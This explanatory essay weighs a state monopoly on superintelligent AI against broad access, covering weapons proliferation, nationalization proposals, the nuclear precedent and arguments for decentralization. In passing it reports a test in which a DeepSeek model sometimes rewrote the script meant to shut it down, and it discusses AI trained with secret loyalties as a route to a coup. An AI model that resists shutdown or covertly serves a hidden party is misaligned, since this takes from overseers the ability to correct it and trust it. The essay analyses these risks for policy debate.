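# State monopoly or broad access: security and the concentration of power over superintelligent AI

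## What a state monopoly and broad access would mean

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. It remains hypothetical, but people already disagree about who should have it. Some want a state monopoly, in which only one government holds the most powerful AI. They expect superintelligence to make weapons of mass destruction cheap, and they do not want those weapons to spread. Others want broad access, in which many independent parties can hold, or at least use, AI near the strongest level. They fear that a government with sole control of superintelligence could rule unchecked, perhaps permanently.

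### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as human experts at nearly all intellectual work, such as drafting contracts, debugging chip designs and planning clinical trials. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a lower bar, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models from 0% to 100% with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people.

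*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a superintelligence as a system more capable than a large organization of humans. For example, one such system might do better research than a national laboratory. Models already do some work of this caliber. The report mentions a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But AGI and superintelligence both require breadth, so excelling at mathematics and programming is not enough for a model to qualify as either.

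In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order kept the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The government's term therefore includes even spam filters, which are not superintelligence in the sense used here.

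Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights, which is used to run the model. Open weights means that the developer publishes this file. As Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, anyone with the computing power can then use the model however they like, including for cyberattacks. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases models this way, mostly under the permissive MIT license. A start-up in Nairobi can download one, alter it, and keep running it even if DeepSeek later regrets the release.

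Gated access means that only approved parties can use a model. Anthropic at first offered its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, only to a handful of partners in a program called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar consortium called Daybreak, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Glasswing partners could use Mythos for cybersecurity.

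Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to more holders, by release, theft or independent development. A spy who copies the weights of a restricted model causes proliferation, and so does a second laboratory that reaches the same capability on its own. Falling costs help latecomers, who may soon be able to afford a capability that only a superpower can afford today. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They add that the real decline could be slower, and that contests such as cyberdefense may always require the newest and largest models.

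Power concentration means that a small group gains control over others that nobody outside the group can check. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. Within a few years, those advisers draft most proposals and evaluate the options, always slightly in Apex's favor. Every major decision goes the way Apex's executives want, so the state no longer runs its own project. Power could also concentrate abruptly through an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power using AI in place of human supporters.

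Lock-in happens when something such as a regime or a set of values becomes extremely hard to reverse. If the Romans had been able to lock in their values, slavery might still be legal. Past dictatorships had some natural limits, because dictators died and needed soldiers and workers who might refuse to cooperate. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could remove both limits, since a government run by AI systems could keep applying a dead leader's values, and strikes would achieve nothing if machines did all the work.

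### What "control of AI" can mean

Controlling an AI system can mean possessing the model, using it, or deciding what goals and rules it is trained on. A government or company can have any of these kinds of control without the others, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found similar confusion in calls to "democratize" AI. Some people wanted more people to use it, while others wanted more people to help develop it, share its profits, or have a say in its governance. These goals sometimes conflict, and publishing a model's weights serves some of them much better than others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) concludes that it does least for governance, because the public gains little influence over how developers build AI or what governments permit. A few employees may still choose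 the aims of a model that millions of people download.

Democratic control is also possible without broad access. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) reserves the word "democratic" for systems whose development, alignment and governance democratic processes have substantially shaped, and explicitly separates this from making AI open and accessible. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) extends the idea from development to deployment and treats the AI as a social choice function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Neither proposal requires the public to have the weights. An elected assembly could in principle write the rules for a model kept in a single guarded building, though the people in the building might not follow them.

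A state with a monopoly on superintelligent AI would not necessarily control the AI's goals. Suppose an army buys a command system, receives its weights, and uses it every day. If the contractor's engineers secretly trained the system to serve the contractor, it may not serve the army as expected. 80,000 Hours calls this a secret loyalty and lists it as one route to a coup. Another route doesn't require secrecy, since officials might train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. Anyone who has the weights can retrain their own copy to change its goals, but only if they know that something needs changing.

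### Holders and users

A holder is a party that possesses a model and can run it without anyone else's permission or limits. A user is a party that uses a model as a service, on terms the holder sets and can withdraw. A person typing into a chatbot is a user, and so is a bank that has built its whole fraud department on the same chatbot's API (the interface through which other programs send it requests).

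The holder's terms can greatly affect what the model does. In November 2026 the research organization Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model that sometimes tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so at a rate of 12% with the provider's filters active and 40% without them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Users of a filtered service get the filters whether they want them or not, but someone who runs the weights on their own machines can leave them out. Similarly, a holder can block a user's request for help with a pathogen but can't impose that limit on another holder.

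This dependence also means that users can lose access to a model. In June 2026 customers lost Anthropic's Fable model after a US government order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the disruption as arbitrary. One order to a service provider can cut off every customer at once, whereas no comparable order can recall a model file from thousands of private computers.

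Companies and governments have begun to write the distinction into their rules. A policy that DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026 requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights. China's draft export controls make a similar distinction. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), officials plan to let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, while Beijing would oversee transfers of the underlying technology and its deployment on servers abroad.

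Many proposals for a monopoly also rely on this distinction. The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* proposes that governments keep superintelligence to themselves but let ordinary people use a great deal of AI. In the terms above, almost everyone would be a user without being a holder. People could, for example, develop drugs with superhuman AI medical researchers that the authorities monitor and have built to refuse requests for bioweapons.

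Access is worth more when several companies can offer it, because a customer cut off by one can go to a rival, which has a commercial reason to accept them. In the research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a single project that lets many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. This could spread the benefits widely. But Forethought notes that competing projects have to sell access to survive, while a single project would provide it only as a matter of policy, which is easier to reverse.

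### The range of arrangements

Several arrangements fall between one government holding all the weights and everyone having a copy. The table is ordered from most to least restrictive.

| Arrangement | Who holds the strongest models | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Single state project | One government | Whomever the government chooses |
| A few licensed companies | Companies with a government license | Customers, as far as the license allows |
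| Gated access | The developer | Parties that the developer or the government approves |
| General commercial access | Each developer, for its own models | Nearly anyone who pays and accepts the terms |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | The holders, and anyone they choose to serve |

The order is a little rough. Moving from a state project to licensed companies, or from commercial access to open weights, changes who holds the models, while moving from gated to general commercial access changes only who uses them. The arrangements can also combine. A state project could sell its models to everyone, as in the scheme Forethought considers, and a licensed company could keep its best model for twenty approved customers. Only the top row is a state monopoly. The bottom two rows are both broad access, but they differ a lot, since commercial access can leave the whole world dependent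 on three or four companies.

In late 2026, the United States is between licensed companies and general commercial access, and China is closer to open weights. American companies keep control of their strongest models and sell the public access to many of them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describe the government process for these models as de facto licensing, though a White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve companies' releases. Chinese companies still publish the weights of strong models, but with the export controls Beijing "is making clear that it can" stop them, according to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026).

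### The puzzle

People who make the security case for a monopoly want as few parties as possible to hold superintelligent AI, because any holder might use it to cause a catastrophe. They worry most about offense-dominant weapons, which take far fewer resources to attack with than to defend against. If AI can design such a weapon, a single reckless or malicious holder may be enough, and each additional holder makes it more likely that there is one.

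Advocates of broad access want to keep the number of capable parties outside the government high, because these parties could resist a ruler. In the starkest version of this argument, a reader who replied to the essay on offense-dominant weapons said that the powerful respect the public only as long as the public can hurt them, so cheap weapons in many hands are a good thing. Other versions involve much milder resistance. Forethought envisions rival AI projects with enough expertise to discover a secret loyalty and an interest in exposing it. 80,000 Hours would share the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties such as Congress and auditors.

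The two sides can agree on the facts and still reach different conclusions. 80,000 Hours, which ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, accepts that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one party had access to dangerous capabilities. But the organizations that could misuse a model are often the same ones that could check the government's power. Suppose a government and nineteen other organizations each hold a copy of a model that can design a pandemic virus and can also check the government's own AI for secret loyalties. Confiscating the other nineteen copies would remove nineteen possible sources of a pandemic, but also every auditor the government does not control.

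The overlap between those who could cause a catastrophe and those who could resist a ruler need not be complete, and the obvious way to reduce it is to make people users instead of holders. If safeguards are reliable, few users could cause a catastrophe. Users could still help resist a ruler by using the AI to investigate abuses or organize opposition, but only while the service stays on, and a ruler who is the only holder can switch it off.

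## The security case for a state monopoly

The security case for a state monopoly requires only the belief that a world with many holders of superintelligent AI would be worse. Someone can believe this without thinking highly of governments. The essay on offense-dominant weapons gives a full recent version of the case. Its author works on limiting the spread of AI with offensive capabilities, and wrote it partly to look for weaknesses in the argument.

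### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will make at least one weapon very destructive, cheap to build and extremely hard to defend against.
2. The cost of training an AI with any given capability keeps falling.
3. Nobody can recall a model once its weights have spread.
4. Deterrence works among a few parties but fails among many.
5. Stopping others from building dangerous AI takes stronger AI than they have.

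The security case for a state monopoly requires only one cheap and devastating weapon that defenders fail to stop. The balance between attack and defense surely differs between viruses and software, and the argument allows that defenders will win in some fields. In cryptography, for example, scrambling a message takes very little computation, and unscrambling it without the key is practically impossible. But attackers could instead use swarms of insect-sized drones, or mirror life, which are organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses and which immune systems might fail to recognize. A defender has to prepare for all of these, while an attacker can pick whichever one the defender has neglected, or release two pandemics at once in a country that prepared for one.

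Falling costs make policing harder every year. If training a model that can design such a weapon costs $10 billion at first and the cost halves every year, it will be about $10 million after ten years. The authorities might have to watch a dozen companies and governments at the start, but by the end thousands of firms, universities and rich individuals could afford the training. The author concludes that the more AI spreads early on, the more intrusive enforcement has to become and the less it achieves.

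Nobody can recall a model once it has been released, so a government can't try openness and then reverse the decision. The author can also use this point to answer people who expect defenses to win eventually. Even if vaccines, air filters and secure software could one day make superintelligence safe to share, deploying them everywhere would take time, and until then somebody would have to restrict access to the models.

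The premise about deterrence comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But the threat of retaliation may not deter terrorists or a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend. Rational parties can also misjudge each other, and the number of pairs that could do so rises from one with two parties to 1,225 with fifty. Finally, a country can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it. It can usually trace a missile, but an engineered virus might have come from any of several hundred laboratories.

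Finally, somebody has to enforce the limits by finding hidden training runs and shutting them down. The party running them may already have terrible weapons and threaten to use them, and the threat may work if that party's AI is as good as the enforcer's. On this view, the enforcer therefore needs a clear lead, which it could use in two ways. It could keep widening its surveillance as training gets cheaper, or it could act once, early on, to take away everyone else's ability to build such systems, which people in the field call a pivotal act.

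### Which conclusion needs which premise

People who accept only some of the five premises support milder policies than a monopoly. Even those who accept all five need a further reason to want a single holder.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Developers should not publish the weights of the most dangerous models | Cheap, devastating weapons; no recall; deterrence that fails among many |
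| Governments should also stop most other parties from training such models | All of that, plus falling training costs |
| The enforcers should keep the strongest AI for themselves | All of that, plus the need for superior AI in enforcement |
| One government should be the only holder | All of that, plus a reason why two governments could not share the job |

A handful of private companies that guard their weights and sell filtered access would meet the requirement in the top row. Policing training becomes necessary as costs fall, because one company's restraint achieves little when a careless competitor can afford to train the same model. Even then, an inspectorate with no special AI of its own might be enough, unless enforcement requires superior AI.

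The essay's author does not argue for the bottom row, a single holder. He or she expects the United States and China to nationalize their leading laboratories and then work together to keep everyone else out, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If deterrence works between two parties, the five premises give no reason to eliminate the second. Someone who wants a single holder must also argue that the race between the two would be too dangerous, or that the other government would be intolerable as a holder.

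The argument also assumes that the remaining holder would not be far more dangerous than those excluded. A government could itself use the weapon, lose control of its AI, or let a spy copy the weights. If the risks are small and independent, cutting fifty holders to one reduces the chance of a catastrophic attack unless that one is about fifty times as dangerous as the typical holder. Even quite a bad government might be less dangerous than that. But this comparison leaves out what the government might do to its own citizens, which is the opposing side's main worry.

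In a discussion of alternatives with the author, Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration, agreed that some concentration of power is probably necessary, and possibly a lot, but suggested spreading power widely while building defenses. Hadshar thought this would not work if some parties' AI were far ahead of the rest, but that parties with roughly equal AI might be able to create defended enclaves.

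The author favors building defenses too, because they make it safe to share more capable AI. If the world could defend itself against mirror life but not against tiny drones, people could safely have models that can design mirror life but not such drones. But the author doubts that defenders will find an answer to every weapon, or that controlling ingredients, as governments now do with uranium, would stop the rest. The author argues that a state able to monitor every order of biological supplies and find every hidden laboratory could just as well restrict the AI.

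That reply seems hasty. It depends on two assumptions, that the dangerous ingredients will be as common as ordinary laboratory supplies and that laboratories are no easier to monitor than data centers. If either assumption is false for some weapon, controlling its ingredients would be the milder policy.

The author proposes to address concentrated power by widening political control over a small number of AI systems. For example, Congress might vote on a system's priorities, or the system might consult digital stand-ins for all the voters it represents. The author also expects that most people could live well even if this failed, because abundance would let whoever was in charge be generous while giving up little.

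### Bostrom's vulnerable world

An older form of the argument concerns technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Physicists in the early 1930s could not have ruled this out. Governments could hardly have banned glass, and in a population of billions somebody would have set off an explosion.

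Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate on global problems. And people's motives vary widely, so a few would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly.

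He considers holding back dangerous technologies and changing people's motives, but puts more weight on preventive policing to deal with individuals and global governance to deal with states. In the extreme form of preventive policing, everyone wears a device that continuously records sound and video, AI screens the recordings, and officers step in before a suspected crime happens. Global governance would help, for example, when whichever country strikes first can expect to win. Neither remedy can replace the other, because a world government could still lose cities to people with homemade bombs if its police were weak, and separate states could still go to war with one another even if each had perfect police.

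In the newer argument, superintelligence is both a source of black balls and the tool for carrying out the two remedies, policing and global governance. A state with a large enough lead in AI could find dangerous projects at home and force other states to stop theirs. But the hypothesis requires only that the policing and governance work, so an effective treaty organization would also satisfy it. Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance and global governance could help a tyranny take hold, and he presents the hypothesis as a reason for them that other reasons could outweigh.

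### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the call for a Manhattan Project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI whether or not anyone argued for it. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He did not think this required literal nationalization. The companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and could pursue civilian uses on their own once the most dangerous period had passed.

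Though he called his main claim a forecast, he also gave reasons to want the project, the most important being the risk of theft. He argued that no start-up could protect its weights from the full effort of Chinese intelligence, so a superintelligence built in a private laboratory would soon reach China and then dozens of rogue states. If he is right, private companies can't achieve even the mildest conclusion in the table, because a stolen model spreads much like a published one. He favored one side over a partnership of rivals because he thought authoritarian governments must not win the race. He wanted an American-led coalition of democracies to hold superintelligence and to offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

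Aschenbrenner also argued that superintelligence would be a weapon, and that chief executives should not command weapons. He wrote that Americans keep their government's nuclear power in check through courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, not through "lots of private companies with their own nuclear arsenals". But *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) points out that the president alone can decide to launch. Most Americans tell pollsters that they are uncomfortable with this, and some members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make the decision.

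In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of the report's key recommendations, and all twelve members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most people would call superintelligence.

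The money would go to AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts, and their suppliers would get a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of nearly all other business. To beat China, the commission wanted the Manhattan Project's speed and budget, but its key recommendation did not ask for a government monopoly, and neither the contracts nor the rating would create one.

Several of Aschenbrenner's other predictions have come true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article confirming that spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defense budget, that AI companies have become targets for Chinese spies, and that AI outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. The government has also moved closer to the industry. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That July, the Pentagon gave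 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. In 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned that he could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

All of this falls well short of a merged laboratory at a secure site. In early December 2026 the leading American companies still competed with one another and held their own models. Aschenbrenner's forecast window runs to the end of 2028, so he may yet be right. A secret project is conceivable, and he notes that even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project. But colleagues would probably notice if hundreds of leading AI researchers left their jobs to join one.

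### The nuclear precedent

When the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The report concluded that inspections alone were unlikely to stop countries from making bombs in secret, and proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations.

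Under the plan, commonly called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an international Atomic Development Authority would control raw materials, run the production plants and do all research on explosives. Nations could still do most other research and operate safer reactors, under the authority's licenses and inspections. According to Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the authority would own the world's nuclear resources from the uranium mines onward and give each country only as much fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) as its reactors needed.

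President Truman adopted the plan as policy. Bernard Baruch added punishments that no country could veto and presented the revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union would have given up its chance to build any.

Congress meanwhile set up a monopoly at home. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", and a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the army's bomb program in January 1947. The act also ended most cooperation with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952.

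The domestic monopoly on nuclear weapons succeeded. No American company has ever owned a finished nuclear weapon, and private nuclear power still grew after Congress loosened the rules in 1954. The international monopoly lasted four years. The United States did not use its lead to stop Stalin's bomb project, because that might have meant starting another war. This is a problem for the security case, which needs an enforcer that has a lead and is willing to use it. However, only a few states have acquired nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war since 1945, which fits the claim that deterrence can work among a small number of parties.

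AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that mostly make a monopoly harder to keep. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, objects that a state can fence off a reactor and guard its uranium, while AI consists of code and know-how that have already spread to universities, online repositories and millions of laptops. This is true of today's models, but the security case is about models not yet built. Training them will probably take many chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier to find than files. The greater difficulty comes after training, because a thief who copies a model's weights needs only computers to run it, while a country that steals the design of a bomb still has to produce the plutonium.

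Gibbons quotes two experts who say nuclear technology has no equivalent to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve. States never had to decide which customers could use nuclear weapons, though they did have to separate weapons from civilian nuclear power. The 1946 committee thought this separation feasible and titled one chapter of its report "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries". The boundary is much less clear for AI, because a model that can design a vaccine may also be able to work out how to make a virus more dangerous.

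Supporters of a monopoly hope to separate safe uses from dangerous ones by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The committee had a similar idea, called denaturing, for altering fissile material so that it could still fuel a reactor but would be hard to use in a bomb. A statement published with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report later admitted that the public had misunderstood how much safety denaturing could offer, partly because the technical facts were secret. Refusal training is also an imperfect barrier, since anyone who steals the model's weights can try to undo it.

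### Nationalization for other reasons

In 2026 several writers called on governments to take over AI companies. Some used the language of the security case, but most of their reasons were about who should own the companies and how much power the owners should have.

The clearest example is the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He leaves open whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud, but wants them nationalized either way. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls the matter a "sovereignty question" and says the owners should get nothing.

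Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, which among other things lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. The Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, and a year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. In his earlier article for Forever Wars, Ackerman therefore suggested contract terms just short of confiscation. He also wrote that people need not believe the industry's claims about national security to use those claims against it, so his argument does not depend on any of the five premises.

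Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly an economist at the International Monetary Fund, come closer to the security case. According to Khanna's summary of their article, their first concern is safety, because rogue actors could attack power grids or design a lethal pathogen. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it has both peaceful and military uses. But they also argue that a few firms could turn economic power into political power, and that the public deserves a dividend because it paid for the early research and generated the training data. The description of DBS Economics & Strategy's podcast *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett* includes the question of whether governments should nationalize AI or at least hold a substantial part of its equity.

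Holding equity does little for security by itself, because a government could own half of every AI company without changing who can run the models. This would be true of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, in which a public fund would take 50% of the stock of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* on Schneier on Security. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, on the same site, proposes full public ownership, with salaries in line with the civil service. Even a fully public company could publish its weights, and might feel more obliged to do so than a private one. Conversely, Aschenbrenner's project could restrict the strongest models to a secure site while private shareholders kept their stakes.

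Opponents sometimes conflate the arguments too. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, says that every technological revolution brings the same calls for central control, whether in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing wealth. But a good argument against the government sharing out AI's profits doesn't address worries about mirror life.

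Khanna's practical objection applies to both kinds of nationalization. Governments are seldom the fastest builders of new technology, so state ownership might well produce safer AI but would very likely make it slower to develop and less capable. Someone who mainly wants a public dividend can weigh this drawback against the benefits, but it is more serious for someone who wants a monopoly for security, because a government whose AI falls behind can't police the projects that have overtaken it.

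## The case for broad access

Most prominent advocates of broad access accept that advanced AI is dangerous, but they think that keeping it in a few hands is dangerous too, and that people who fear misuse tend to underrate this. They make four arguments: access gives people a counterweight to rulers and companies, many independent experts find more errors, protective tools should spread as widely as possible, and everyone deserves a fair share of the benefits. Only some of these arguments depend on people possessing the models rather than just using them.

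### A counterweight to rulers and companies

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a safety-minded company or a benevolent AI. He notes that not all of America's presidents have been good people, and he credits the country's 250 years of survival to its checks and balances. He also doubts that a country can centralize AI first and share control later, because revolutions often end in dictatorship. If he is right, governments that kept superintelligence to themselves and promised to widen political control over it later would probably never do so.

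Barak compares fear of AI to earlier fears that officials cited to justify taking away freedoms. The Soviet spies of the McCarthy years were real, and so were the terrorists the National Security Agency faced when Edward Snowden worked there, but he thinks the added safety was not worth the lost liberty. The comparison is weaker if the security case is right about weapons, because no terrorist of those years could have started two pandemics at once. Barak wants policy to follow the evidence about both risks and safeguards. That is sensible for a service, because its provider can tighten the rules later, but much riskier for released weights, because nobody can recall them.

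Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, fears that AI will let despots watch everyone, which they could never do before. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he noted that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and worried that 500 officials could control a whole country in the same way. He also ran nine social media polls asking whether people would rather see one group monopolize highly advanced AI for a decade or have everyone wait ten years for it. A majority preferred to wait in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small, and people who answer a cryptocurrency founder's questions are probably unusually suspicious of central authority. Waiting was also the only alternative offered, so the results support having no superintelligence at least as well as they support sharing it.

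In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes full nationalization, government shareholdings and profit-sharing "partnerships" because they all let officials pressure companies. For example, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer also criticizes Federal Communications Commission chairman Brendan Carr for threatening broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. An official with similar influence over an AI company could change what its model tells millions of people. Competing models make this harder, because people who distrust one model can ask another.

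Thierer argues on economic grounds that competition discovers which ideas work, while officials come to protect the firms they supervise. The economist Alfred Kahn described this tendency in 1971, later ran the board that regulated American airline routes and prices, and concluded that the only effective cure was to abolish the board. A companion essay, R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, adds examples of failed European state projects, such as Concorde and the French online network Minitel. These examples count against a government that wants to sell AI to consumers, but they matter less if the government wants to keep a weapon away from everyone else, which it could do at a loss. Thierer prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation, but he doesn't explain how these would deal with a model that can design a pandemic virus.

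His argument requires only that people can use the AI and can choose among companies that the government doesn't control. But for people to resist a government that has turned on them, some of those who possess the AI systems must be beyond that government's reach. Ten American companies are a weak counterweight if one order can make all ten cut off the opposition. A foreign company or widely copied open weights would be harder to shut down, but these are what people who favor a monopoly on security grounds most want to eliminate.

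### Independent experts and the "permissioned frontier"

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the technology companies Databricks and Perplexity, argues in a July 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, that medicine, aviation and engineering progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He writes that AI is instead moving toward a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can work on the strongest systems only if a few people at a few private companies let them. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, which universities can't afford.

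Konwinski gives the example of an Anthropic policy that let the company silently worsen a model's answers when a customer seemed to be using them to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski complains that the company assumed it had the right to decide. The secrecy was also a practical problem, because a scientist who unknowingly tests a weakened model will underestimate what the full model can do.

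Companies influence outside scrutiny in other ways too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will also pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The laboratories are also hiring professors and students away from universities, and Frazier's *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern the laboratories.

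Konwinski proposes a research commons where scientists from many institutions would share large amounts of computing power, support staff and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He admits it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers toward safety techniques and model designs that the laboratories overlook. He also rejects the idea of openness at all costs, so the commons might not publish everything it built. Its main weakness is that it would still need the companies' permission to study the strongest models, and some errors may appear only in those.

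A commons could also take on its funders' priorities. Konwinski launched the Laude Institute, whose Moonshots program combines money from the technology industry with $17.25 million from the National Science Foundation. The program gives eight teams $250,000 each and lets them compete for another $10 million. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, compares the program to a start-up accelerator and objects that its topics favor research the industry wants.

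Many testers are more likely than a few to find a particular flaw. If each independently has a 10% chance of finding it, ten testers will find it about 65% of the time, and fifty will find it more than 99% of the time. The same is true of fifty attackers, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can repair the flaw once a friendly tester reports it. The provider of a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once. If the weights are public, the developer can release a better version, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

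Users can find errors in a model's behavior without access to its weights, as long as the provider cannot cut them off for publishing unfavorable results. Checking whether the model is secretly loyal to someone may require the weights, but auditors could study them in a secure facility without keeping a copy.

### Defensive accelerationism

Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people, especially those that work without a central authority. He calls this d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", where "differential" means advancing some technologies faster than others. The name plays on effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress in general. Buterin's program includes physical defenses such as infrastructure that keeps working during a war, biological defenses such as air filters and vaccines,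 cybersecurity, and "info defense", such as fact-checks that people on opposing political sides approve.

He argues that free societies do best where defense is easy. Switzerland can leave many decisions to its cantons and to referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects war and eventually rule by the strongest. If he is right, better defenses would reduce both dangers that divide the two sides, because fewer attacks would succeed and people would have less reason to submit to a protector.

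In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. A software update lets pocket air testers detect it in a single breath, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Most people rely on filtered air. About 60% put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to make the outbreak shrink.

Buterin explains the program partly by describing what happens without one of its components. If people spread technology without favoring defense, attack stays easy, and someone may cause a catastrophe or take permanent power as the protector. If they build defenses but centralize them, the center may be the danger. He points out that governments funded risky virus research that may have caused Covid, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease is airborne. If they try to hold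 technology back, they give up enormous benefits and whoever cheats gets ahead.

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be enough time. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the world can't finish building defenses such as air filters first. His milder answer is to make users of AI legally liable, along with the companies that build or host it and even the owners of equipment that an AI hacks on the way to a disaster. Every hospital and bank would then have a reason to secure its computers.

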